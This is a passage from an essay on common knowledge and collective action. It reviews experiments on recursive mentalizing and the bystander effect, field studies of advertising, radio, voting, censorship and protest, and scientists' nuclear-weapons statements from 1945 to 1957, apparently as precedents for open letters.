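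Thomas also said that the share of people who tried to work together after a private message stayed at about 15% when the researchers varied the payoffs. Ana's threshold depends on her payoffs, so people who calculated as she does should have tried more often when working together paid more. The researchers concluded that people treat common knowledge as a "distinct cognitive category", which would explain why the loudspeaker affected their choices much more than the payoffs did.

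### When one volunteer is enough

Common knowledge can also make people less willing to act. In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), Thomas, Pinker and their colleagues asked people to imagine being merchants with a steady daily income. On some days the owner of the market needed one merchant to do a chore, which cost that merchant half the day's earnings. If nobody volunteered, every merchant lost the whole day's earnings.

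Each merchant would most like someone else to do the chore, but would rather do it than leave it undone. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Ana would face one if the machine were so dangerous that she would complain even if Ben didn't, but she would prefer that he complain instead.

If the need for help is common knowledge and everyone follows the same strategy, each merchant should volunteer with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between helping and holding back. Since a volunteer keeps half her earnings for certain, this happens when there is an even chance that somebody else will help. Each merchant therefore volunteers half the time in a pair, but only about 16% of the time in a group of five. The chance that nobody helps rises from 25% in the pair to 42% in the group of five.

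When a messenger brings the news, a merchant's best choice depends on how many layers of knowledge she has. The table follows Pinker's explanation in an excerpt from his 2025 book, published in Behavioral Scientist.

| What the merchant knows about the other merchant | What she should expect him to do | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He may not know that help is needed | Tended to help |
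| He knows, but thinks she doesn't | Help, because he thinks nobody else will | Tended to hold back |
| He knows that she knows, but thinks she is unaware that he does | Hold back, because he expects her to help | Tended to help |
| He knows that she knows that he knows, but no more | Help, because he expects her to hold back | Tended to hold back |
| Both heard the loudspeaker | He could do either | In between |

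After the loudspeaker announcement, people helped less in groups of five than in pairs. After a private message, group size made little or no difference. Psychologists have traditionally explained such results by saying that each bystander feels less responsible when others are present. That could account for the effect of group size, since someone who gets a private message may feel solely responsible. It doesn't explain why people's willingness to help went up and down with each extra layer. To respond that way, they must have kept track of who knew what, although the messenger made this easier by spelling out the layers.

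Whether a public appeal helps organisers depends on how many people they need. A public appeal for 40 employees to walk out can reassure each of them that others will join. But a public appeal for one employee to report a fault gives everyone a reason to wait for someone else to do it, so a private request to one person might work better.

### Eighteen layers of knowledge about a car crash

The butcher and baker may have responded to the loudspeaker without thinking about each other's knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, acknowledge this and compare it to the way coral releases its eggs and sperm at the full moon. Their own experiments asked people directly what two characters knew about each other's knowledge.

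Pinker and James Lee had already run a similar experiment on innuendo, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Participants read about a man who, after dinner with a colleague, either invited her to see the view from his balcony or openly suggested sex. When he hinted, participants became less certain with each further layer of what the two thought about each other's thoughts. When he asked outright, participants' certainty stayed the same across the layers.

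In Study 1, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 69 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded nine who misunderstood the stories. Each participant read three stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, they are talking in their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In the one-sided version, Edward is alone in the garden, and Sally's roommate phones to tell her about the crash and that Edward saw it. In the reciprocal version, the roommate then goes outside and tells Edward about the call. The other stories involved a rude gesture on a train and a complaint about Edward's ringtone.

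Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was having particular thoughts. The simplest thought was that a crash had just happened, the two-layer thought was "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", and the longest had six layers. For public events, average confidence was 87.7% for the simplest thought, 76.2% at two layers, 74.1% at four and 72.5% at six. If each pair of layers had reduced confidence by the same proportion as the first pair, confidence would have fallen to about 58% at six layers. People apparently did not need to work through every layer to accept the later ones.

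The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which hardly anyone could follow, and asked which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought that Edward and Sally had this knowledge however many layers were added, the second thought that they did not, and the third had no idea. For public events, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator and 13.3% with the second. For one-sided knowledge, 23.3% agreed with the first, although the story gave them no grounds to.

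Study 2 used cartoons instead of written stories, in case people had struggled more with the sentences than with the ideas. The researchers recruited 59 people through the website Prolific and excluded two who failed attention checks. Everyone watched four versions of a scene in which two library guards see a student spill coffee.

- In the private version, bookshelves hide the guards from each other.
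- In the reciprocal version, each guard secretly looks through a gap and sees the other watching the spill.
- In the doubly reciprocal version, each later learns from security footage that the other saw them watching.
- In the public version, the guards stand in the open and see each other see the spill.

This time 89.5% of participants accepted the endless layers for the public version, compared with 17.5% for the private one. Participants were almost as confident that the guards in the open had thoughts with two, four and six layers as they were that those guards knew about the spill. For the hidden guards, confidence in these thoughts was between 30.2% and 35.5%, when it should have been zero.

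The cartoons may have made the task too easy. Arrows ran from each guard's eyes to whatever the guard was looking at, so viewers of the public version could see that each guard had noticed the other. Everyone also watched all four versions, and comparing them may have revealed what the researchers were interested in.

### A sense that something is public

De Freitas and colleagues think people recognise common knowledge by combining two abilities. People can reason through two or three layers of knowledge about knowledge before they start to lose track. They can also sense that some events are public, or "out there", which lets them accept further layers without working through them.

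The event must be openly visible as well as striking. If the residents of a block of flats all watch a vandal through gaps in their curtains, each sees the vandal clearly, but none sees the others watching. The account closely resembles Lewis's, and the 18-layer question is a rough test of both.

The researchers also describe two errors. In recursion collapse, people lose track of the layers, which may be why participants became a little less confident about the longer thoughts even after public events. If Ana made this error after the loudspeaker announcement, she might stay at her post when she could safely have gone to the manager's office. In recursion extrapolation, people assume that something is common knowledge when they have only private knowledge or a few layers. If Ana made this error after receiving the inspector's separate letter, she might go to the office and find herself alone.

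Extrapolating is often sensible. A child who learns a new word from one adult can usually assume that other people know it too. But even experts can extrapolate wrongly. Study 2 had no question about whether Edward knew that Sally knew about the spill, which would have separated the private version from the reciprocal one. De Freitas and colleagues explain in a footnote that De Freitas and Pinker had assumed that one-sided knowledge justified two layers, until Huang noticed the mistake.

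Some of the apparent extrapolation may come from the rating scale, since people often avoid the ends of a slider. The researchers doubt that this explains all of it, because participants in Study 1 attributed more of the unjustified thoughts to characters with reciprocal knowledge than to those with one-sided knowledge. About a fifth of participants also gave the wrong answer to the 18-layer question for one-sided or private knowledge, even though that question had no slider.

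Both studies were small and used stories with only two characters, whereas a reader of an open letter has to think about hundreds of people, some of whom may not have seen it. The studies measured only what people said about fictional characters. Participants didn't have to decide whether to act themselves, so the results can't show that people who accept endless layers of knowledge will take any risk based on them. Pinker had also proposed the public-salience account in his book before he helped to test it.

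### Experiments by other researchers

*The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) reports experiments with larger groups at Boston College. Six players each had 30 cents, which they could keep or put into a shared pot. If enough people contributed, the researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six. Otherwise, the contributors lost their money. Some players learned that everyone had seen the same instructions and knew the others had too. Others learned how many contributors the group needed but could not be certain that anyone else knew.

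Common knowledge raised contributions from 69% to 76% in an experiment with 2,252 people, and from 74% to 80% in another with 1,859. These effects are much smaller than Thomas's, perhaps partly because most people contributed even without common knowledge. They may have guessed that the others had seen the same instructions.

When success required all six players to contribute, the game was a coordination problem like Ana and Ben's, and each player received 60 cents if it succeeded. Common knowledge raised the contribution rate in this version from 65% to 78% in the first experiment. Even at 78%, a player's five partners would all contribute only about 29% of the time, so contributing still earned about 17 cents on average, less than the 30 cents a player got by keeping the money.

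Deutchman also asked players how many others they expected to contribute. Once he controlled for these expectations, common knowledge had no clear effect. A participation effect should produce this result, although people who had decided to contribute may have raised their estimates to justify the decision. In the second experiment, players earned 10 cents for a correct guess, and some guessed before choosing whether to contribute. A separate study found that children could use common knowledge to coordinate by age six.

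Danish researchers found much more extrapolation than the Harvard group did. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had 802 people play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time. They should meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, and otherwise go to their offices. If they go to different places, both get a large penalty.

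Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to her office, because her colleague may arrive at 9:00 and go straight to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then do the same, because her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and reasoned this way, and so on back to the earliest arrivals. As in Rubinstein's e-mail game, extra layers of knowledge never remove the risk. If both players had always gone to their offices, each could have kept $9.80 of a $10 bonus, but the 680 people who played online kept $2.36 on average. About 90% of players who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50, and these shares changed little with practice.

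The losses don't prove that players misunderstood the game. A player who had followed the whole argument but expected her colleague not to would still go to the canteen at 8:20, because going to the office while the colleague waits in the canteen loses as much as the reverse. The players' answers afterwards are better evidence of misunderstanding. When the researchers asked what arrival time would be safe if the colleagues could agree on one beforehand, fewer than 4% correctly said there was none.

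In addition, 89% said that for someone arriving at 8:10 it was common knowledge that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00, although that person knows of only four layers. Many players may have used "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, and four layers also give people more to extrapolate from than Edward had in the one-sided stories. Bolander et al. point out that outside the laboratory the two colleagues would probably phone each other.

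## Field evidence from advertising, radio and protests

Chwe tested his theory on television advertising, where companies spend millions, compared with the few dollars at stake in the Danish experiment. Some products create a coordination problem because people are more likely to buy them when others do. Chwe calls these products social goods. Shops accept a credit card only if enough customers carry it, and customers want one only if enough shops accept it. Many people also want to see a film that others are talking about, or serve a beer their guests will know. Companies that sell social goods should be willing to pay for viewers to know that many others are watching.

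### The price of a popular show

The Super Bowl is an obvious source of evidence because everyone watching knows that the audience is huge. Discover launched its credit card with six commercials during the 1986 game. Between 1989 and 2000, the Super Bowl carried 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. The journalist Tim Noah called Super Bowl slots a waste of money because a combination of other slots could reach up to 60% more adults aged 18 to 49. Nyhan (2005) replied, citing Chwe, that Noah had overlooked that Super Bowl viewers know many others are watching.

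The Super Bowl is only one programme, so Chwe also studied 119 brands that advertised on the three main American networks during three months of 1988 and 1989. He classed 18 of them as social: 13 beers, two computer brands, Domino's Pizza, Gallo wines and the US Army. The other 101 were mostly things people use at home, such as cereal and deodorant. The social brands advertised on shows that reached an average of 7.1 million households, compared with 5.6 million for the other brands. They also paid nearly twice as much per thousand households, at an average of $10.20 compared with $5.40.

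Much of this gap reflects who was watching. Advertisers pay more to reach rich households and middle-aged men, for example. When Chwe compared monthly campaigns and adjusted for age, sex, income, region and the share of households each campaign reached, the gap fell from $4.29 to $1.17, which is still a premium of about 20%. In a separate calculation with similar adjustments, he found that 2.6 million extra households raised the price per thousand by 10 to 15%.

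Many other brands had budgets as large as the social brands' and paid much less per household, so social brands probably don't pay more just because they advertise more and run out of cheap slots. They also paid more whatever share of households they reached, so the reason is probably not that they need popular shows to reach people who seldom watch television. Networks might charge more for popular shows because there are few of them, or because viewers remember the commercials better, but Chwe saw no obvious reason why either would matter more to a brewer than to a soap company.

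He was more worried that his results might reflect something particular to beer drinkers. Advertisements for razors, which he classed as non-social, reached an average of 7.8 million households and cost $9.70 per thousand, much like those for beer. Only data on other social goods, such as shoes, could settle the question. Publicity also doesn't always help buyers to coordinate. Master Lock advertised at the Super Bowl for twenty years in a row, although a padlock is no more useful to its owner when the neighbours have the same one. Its customers may have wanted thieves to know that the lock was tough.

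Buyers might also coordinate without knowing the size of the audience. In the model from *Advertising and Coordination in Markets with Consumption Scale Effects*, people who see no advertisement for a product conclude that it is probably not worth much, so companies advertise to avoid this. That would explain why social brands advertise heavily, but it less easily explains why they pay extra for shows that everybody knows are popular. Chwe's price data are evidence of what advertisers believe about viewers, but they don't show that anyone bought a beer because other people had seen the commercial.

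### A radio drama heard alone and in public

A more direct test is to deliver the same message privately to some people and publicly to others. Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, did this in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico. With UNESCO, he arranged for the town hall's loudspeaker to broadcast a 57-minute drama about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. Hills blocked the sound from reaching part of the community.

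Arias invited randomly chosen households within the loudspeaker's range to listen together in a cafeteria. He gave a CD of the drama to randomly chosen households outside the range, and his staff hinted that nobody else had received one. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people. The table compares each group with people who lived out of range and received nothing. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

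| How people could hear the drama | People surveyed | Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | Index of all six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to listen together | 96 | +0.63 | +0.35 |
| Loudspeaker only | 82 | +0.43 | +0.19 |
| Private CD | 59 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

The CD had no detectable effect on any answer. The public broadcast had its clearest effect on what people thought their neighbours believed, as we would expect from a participation effect. People invited to the cafeteria were also about 20 percentage points more likely than CD listeners to sign a petition for a women's support group. The CD listeners had heard the script's claim that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong, but apparently this was not enough when their neighbours weren't listening.

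Households were not randomly assigned to either side of the hills, although those on each side were similar in the characteristics Arias checked. He also got similar results when he looked only at homes within 300 metres of the town hall. Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, and those that did could talk about the drama afterwards. With 59 people in the CD group, he could easily have missed a modest persuasion effect.

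Some of the answers are also hard to interpret. Arias counted more people saying that violence against women was common in Quialana as progress, because he thought they had become more willing to recognise abuse as violence. But people who could hear the public broadcast also became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. They may have learned both that others disapproved of violence and that it was widespread.

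### Radio in Rwanda

Hills also blocked radio signals in Rwanda, where the station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis during the 1994 genocide. In a 2014 paper, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good reception to villages where the terrain weakened the signal. He attributed about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. The effects grew with coverage, and reception in one village also increased militia violence in nearby villages.

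We would expect this if people were more willing to join in when they thought others would. However, militias can also travel, and listeners can repeat what they heard to people without a radio. Listeners also learned from the broadcasts that the authorities supported the killing, which would have changed what they expected to happen to them if they took part. Since no group heard the same broadcasts privately, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the broadcasts being public.

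In a later year-long experiment in Rwanda, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had one group listen to a radio drama that encouraged reconciliation and another to a drama about health. Those who heard the reconciliation drama changed their behavior and their views of what was socially acceptable, for example on intermarriage and open dissent, but their personal beliefs changed very little. As in Quialana, people could adjust to what they thought others accepted without being persuaded themselves.

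### Legislators in Benin

Voters in Benin often prefer politicians who bring money or favours to their village. Politicians can see how each village voted, so a village that is alone in backing a hard-working legislator may lose out if somebody else wins. In *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium*, Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues (2017) expected voters to act on information about a legislator's work only if they thought other villages would too.

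Before the 2015 elections, researchers made videos showing how often each legislator attended sessions and asked questions, and how that record compared with other legislators'. Some villagers watched on a smartphone at home, and others at a public screening. Some also saw a civics message about why such work mattered to ordinary people. The researchers showed the videos in twelve villages, roughly a quarter of the total, in each of 15 districts, and in only one village in each of another 15. They told viewers how many other villages were taking part.

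In the official results, voters rewarded good legislators and punished poor ones only when the videos reached many villages and included the civics message. *When Does Information Influence Voters?* (2019) argues that voters must care about the information and believe that others do too.

Public screenings, however, worked no better than private viewings. In a village of about 320 households, word of the videos probably spread quickly either way, which fits Rouchier's point that people can ask each other what they think. News would spread less easily between villages, which may explain why the number of villages taking part did seem to matter. People in Quialana may have needed a public event more because domestic violence is harder to discuss with neighbours than a politician's attendance record.

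The evidence on coverage is fairly thin, since only 15 villages saw the video alone in their district, and the researchers had to split these between villages with good legislators and villages with poor ones. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that legislators lost votes when good news about them did not spread widely. Interviews and surveys suggested that some villagers thought a politician busy making laws would bring them fewer favours.

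### What Chinese censors remove

Chwe observes that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication. For a 2013 paper, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected public posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could act, and later checked which had disappeared. Posts criticizing the government and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than others. The censors mainly removed posts about events that might bring people together on the streets, including posts that took the government's side.

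This supports the view that the government feared joint action more than hostile opinions. But it does not fit Chwe's theory neatly. When thousands of people read the same angry post, they can learn how many others are angry, much as Chileans did when Ricardo Lagos accused Pinochet on television. If this were enough to start a protest, censors should have removed the criticism too. They may have judged that discontented people also needed an occasion and a place to gather.

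Later researchers questioned both halves of the finding. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued that censors were less tolerant than they had seemed, because much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found millions of posts about protests on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They suggested that officials left such posts online partly because the posts helped the government detect unrest. A censor's decision to leave a post online may therefore be weak evidence about whether the post could help people coordinate.

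### The Hong Kong students who stayed at home

In the examples so far, people seemed readier to act when they expected others to join them. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite among students in Hong Kong. Democrats there marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. In 2003, about half a million people marched and the government withdrew a security law.

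A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many other survey participants they thought were planning to. They paid a small bonus for accurate guesses. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students this figure and asked everyone to guess again how many would actually turn up. Two weeks later, they asked who had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students from Hong Kong who answered all three surveys.

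| First guess | Effect of the figure on expected turnout | Marched without seeing the figure | Marched after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 percentage points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 percentage points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Each percentage point increase in the turnout a student expected reduced their own chance of marching by roughly half a percentage point. The students whose initial estimates were furthest off reacted most.

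Most of the obvious sources of error would have biased the result in the opposite direction. A student who took high turnout as a sign that the cause was good, or who thought the researchers wanted her to follow the crowd, would have been more likely to march. Students might also have hidden that they went, but the march had been peaceful, and nearly half of those asked directly said they supported independence for Hong Kong, which was much more sensitive to admit.

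Few students marched, though. The percentages imply a total of 37, only one of whom was among the 113 who had guessed too high and never saw the true figure. The result for students who had guessed too low is only marginally significant. Cantoni and colleagues reassigned the students to imaginary treatment groups 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such differences, and found much the same levels of significance as with the standard tests.

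### Why a bigger crowd can be a reason to stay away

Economists call people's choices complements if each person is more willing to act when others do, as Ana and Ben are. The choices are substitutes if each person is less willing to act when others do, as in the volunteer's dilemma, where one merchant can leave the chore to another.

A march can involve both. Suppose the government will give way if 100,000 people turn out. Someone who expects 20,000 may stay at home because the march will fail. She may join if she learns 95,000 are coming, but if she learns 300,000 are coming, she can stay at home and still enjoy the result. News of a larger turnout therefore encourages people while success is in doubt and discourages them once it seems assured. One person in such a crowd is very unlikely to decide the outcome, but people may still go because they feel needed. Cantoni and colleagues found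 that more altruistic students were more likely to march, which fits this explanation.

Fear may also have played a part. The students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Chwe's argument depends on the assumption that protesters are safer in larger groups. That is reasonable when the police will attack any protest, but a government that tolerates small marches may crack down on a large one.

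Finally, some people march to show others what they stand for, and marching is a stronger sign of a person's views when few others do it. Some students marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected, and their friends held stronger anti-government views than other marchers' friends did. In a survey of 59 people who attended the following year's march, 27 said political activity was an important part of their identity, and 28 said they believed the march would bring political change. Cantoni and colleagues consider the evidence for all three explanations only suggestive.

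The first explanation creates a problem for organisers of open letters. In the firm where a walkout needed 40 people, publishing 60 names assured each willing employee that there would be 20 to spare. But if walking out has drawbacks for those who do it, and everyone benefits when the firm cancels the project, she may decide that her colleagues can manage without her. If more than 20 of the 60 decide this, the walkout fails. Publishing barely enough names might bring out more people than publishing a comfortable surplus, although it would leave no margin for anyone who broke their word.

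### How far the Hong Kong result applies

Cantoni and colleagues think substitution is most likely in long-running movements under governments that allow some dissent, where each march can achieve something short of final victory and there will be another next year. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat, they expect people to be more willing to join when others do. They also accept that a different level of expected turnout could have reversed their result.

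The experiment also left out much of Chwe's argument. The survey gave each student the figure privately, so it changed what they expected others to do without making the figure common knowledge. The figure covered students in general, and most people probably already knew whether their close friends were going. A student who would never march alone might still have gone with three friends, whatever she expected everyone else to do.

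Studies elsewhere have often found that protest spreads. Cantoni and colleagues cite research in which a social network increased turnout in Russia, mobile phones increased it in Africa, and Chilean students were more likely to protest when their peers did. These studies are weaker tests of whether expected turnout affects people's decisions to protest, because people who hear about a protest from friends may also learn where it is or become convinced that it is justified.

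In a 2021 paper, the Hong Kong team, now with Leonardo Bursztyn, gave students an incentive to attend one march and then looked at who went to a later one. The incentive made students more likely to attend the later march only if enough others in their year and subject had also received it, which gives organisers a reason to care about groups. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a student can treat strangers' turnout as a substitute for her own and still be more willing to go if her friends are going.

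In a study published in 2022, Anselm Hager and colleagues gave supporters of a right-wing and a left-wing movement in Germany either high or low official estimates of turnout before two demonstrations. When the estimate for their own side was higher, right-wing supporters became less willing to go and left-wing supporters became more willing. The researchers thought that the left-wing supporters cared more about the social side of protesting. The study measured only whether people intended to go, and intentions can be a poor guide to attendance. In the survey of Hong Kong students, 17% of participants had planned to march, but about 3% did.

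## Scientists' statements on nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1963

Scientists issued several signed warnings about nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1963, and organisers of AI statements have since cited them as precedents. The field experiments in Mexico, Benin and Hong Kong did not test signed warnings from experts. Nobody could compare the scientists' warnings with a control group, so the evidence of their effects comes from letters, memoirs and archives.

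| Statement | First signers | What they asked or promised | How it reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, July 1945 | 70 | No atomic bombs on Japan before a public offer of terms | Secretly, through the army |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 9 July 1955 | 11 | Governments should settle disputes peacefully, and scientists should meet | Press conference |
| Mainau Declaration, 15 July 1955 | 18 | Nations should give up force as a last resort | Public appeal by Nobel laureates |
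| Göttingen Manifesto, April 1957 | 18 | West Germany should do without nuclear weapons, and the signers would not work on them | Newspapers |
| Pauling petition, January 1958 | Over 9,000 | An international agreement to stop nuclear tests | Presented to the United Nations |

### Szilard's secret petition

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. After Germany surrendered, he collected signatures for a petition at the project's Chicago laboratory. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had first published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. An earlier draft, quoted in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, asked Truman, without conditions, not to use the bombs in that phase of the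 war. The final wording was easier to sign, but Truman could learn less from it about how strongly the signers would object if Japan refused the terms.

Szilard wanted the scientists to put their moral objection on record, though he did not expect to change Truman's mind. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, he accepted that the president would probably base his decision largely on expediency, which the petition did not discuss. He wrote in *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and that the project's scientists would have much less excuse for keeping quiet.

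Szilard submitted the petition through the project's chain of command. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it for about a week before passing it to the War Department on 1 August. Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference and apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The president had not read the petition, so it could not persuade him, and the public did not know that the bomb existed. Inside the project, people learned something about each other's views. In Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a man who signed at Oak Ridge in Tennessee recalled meetings there and in Chicago about the political implications of atomic energy. Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, also polled 150 of its scientists that month. Of these, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, while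 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan and another chance to surrender. Daniels reported the figures to his superiors, much as organisers at the firm with 60 willing employees might give their count only to management.

Publicity would have come too late for the scientists to do much together. They had already tested the bomb on 16 July, the day before the date on the final petition, so they had little work left to withhold.

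Signing may still have been risky. Two lists in the project's files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many of them left. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials probably used the lists to retaliate. That is a reasonable guess, but the lists don't show whether they did.

### Eleven signatures from both sides of the Cold War

Scientists could speak much more openly about the bomb once everybody knew it existed, but by the 1950s people judged a warning by which side of the Cold War it came from. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive ash from the test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell described the danger in a BBC broadcast.

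Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist who led the Soviet-backed World Peace Council, was one of the people who wrote to Russell. Russell told Time that he particularly valued the letter because it came from a noted communist. Joliot-Curie wanted an international conference of scientists. Russell thought this would take too long to organise and that public disagreements would spoil its effect, so he proposed a short statement by a few very eminent people whose politics had nothing in common.

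Including signers with opposing politics was a good way to make the statement persuasive. Readers could attribute a communist's warning to loyalty to Moscow, but they would find it harder to explain why an anti-communist had signed the same text. Signers who disagreed politically were also less likely to make the same mistake.

Russell approached Albert Einstein first, realising that other scientists would be more willing to sign something Einstein had endorsed, according to McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto*. Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced Einstein's death, and he thought his plan had failed, but a letter from Einstein agreeing to sign was waiting at his hotel. Einstein's name made it safer for other scientists to join, as the first adopters do in Chwe's later model, although those scientists may also have trusted his judgement.

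Several people refused to sign. Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that Russell invited scientists from the Soviet Union, China and India, but that none signed. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn drafted a reply asking for changes to the text and a meeting of the proposed signers, and submitted it to the Communist Party leadership for approval. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr declined, as did Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission and was preparing his own declaration.

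Joliot-Curie nearly dropped out as well. He was still asking for changes in the final week, and his deputy signed for him only after Russell agreed to qualify the text with notes. Eleven people signed, nine of whom had already won Nobel Prizes. Only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in a communist country, so the list was less balanced than Russell had wanted.

Russell read out the manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. He had booked a small room at Caxton Hall, but news of the event spread and the audience filled the largest one. The signers urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, chaired the launch and remembered hundreds of letters and cables of support. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget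 the rest* also mentions hostile reactions, some from scientists who had declined to sign.

### More laureates, but nothing to join

Six days later, 18 Nobel laureates issued a similar warning on the island of Mainau in Lake Constance, during their annual meeting at nearby Lindau. The Max Planck Society's *Quote from the Mainau Declaration of 1955* credits Hahn with the initiative, while Google Arts & Culture credits the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Max Born signed both the Mainau Declaration and Russell's manifesto.

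The Mainau signers accepted that fear of nuclear weapons might be keeping the peace. But in the passage that *This Day in History* quotes, they called it "a delusion" to think that governments could avoid war for long through this fear. They asked all nations to give up force, even as a last resort.

Within a year, 52 laureates had signed. The extra names may have made the warning more convincing, but they could not make joint action more likely, because the signers had not asked other scientists to do anything. Few of the signers came from communist countries, which had few laureates to ask.

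Hahn had hoped that an appeal by scientists would persuade political leaders to negotiate. The Max Planck Society says that his hope was not fulfilled and that the arms race expanded. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France did meet in Geneva three days after the declaration, but they had arranged the meeting before either group of scientists spoke.

### From a press conference to private meetings

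Joliot-Curie had insisted that Russell's manifesto call for a conference of scientists. Rotblat had been discussing a similar meeting with the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They had decided it would be useful only if scientists from the other side of the Iron Curtain came. Rotblat said in his *Physics Today* article "The Early Days of Pugwash" that such contact had been impossible until Stalin died in 1953.

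According to Pugwash's *Manifesto*, Russell's statement led directly to the first conference, held in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The two-year gap suggests that publicity was not enough. Born thought the time was wrong, and Hahn expected few Americans to attend what they would see as a communist venture. Russell doubted that a conference was necessary. By October 1956 about 20 of some 30 scientists had accepted invitations to a meeting in India, but the organisers ran short of money, and then the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary made travel and politics more difficult.

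The manifesto's publicity helped to find a sponsor. Within days of the launch, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for a meeting at Pugwash, his birthplace. Some of the organisers thought his letter was a hoax, because the town shared its name with a cartoon pirate, Captain Pugwash. The organisers recruited participants by writing to them individually, and the physicist Eric Burhop used his contacts in a left-wing federation of scientists to press Moscow for names. Recruiting this way was slow, but it worked because the group was small.

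Twenty-two scientists came, including seven Americans and three Soviets. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants set up a committee to continue the work, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one of its conferences.

Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how carefully the Pugwash committee protected privacy. It chose whom to invite, set aside small rooms for impromptu talks, and forbade anyone to attribute a remark to the speaker. A Soviet scientist had to show loyalty to his government in public, and an American who publicly agreed with him could damage his own reputation. Privacy let both discuss a compromise without appearing to have accepted it.

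Rotblat gave an example of the kind of tact that Pinker describes. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally proposed that Pugwash send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this because the congress was an obvious propaganda exercise, and the committee turned it down. Topchiev took him aside afterward and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal. The two men understood each other, but Topchiev could still report to Moscow that he had done his duty.

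A drawback of holding the Pugwash conferences in private was that other scientists and the public could not see how many participants agreed. But the organisers were trying to persuade a small number of people with access to power. Their Soviet colleagues belonged to the political elite and reported to the government after each conference, whereas many of the Western founders were outsiders. From about 1960, people close to the American and British governments, including Henry Kissinger, also began to attend.

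### A refusal to work and a demand to stop testing

Hahn and Born were among eighteen leading nuclear scientists, most of them physicists, who issued a different kind of statement from Göttingen in April 1957. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. The scientists replied that each of these weapons could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily, and declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using any.

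Unlike the signers of the 1955 statements, the 18 German physicists made a promise about their own work. Each could keep it whatever the others did, so it didn't depend on a minimum number of signers. But refusing together had more effect, because a government can replace one physicist much more easily than 18 of the best in the country. That effect depended more on whether a German bomb project would have needed these particular people than on how many signed.

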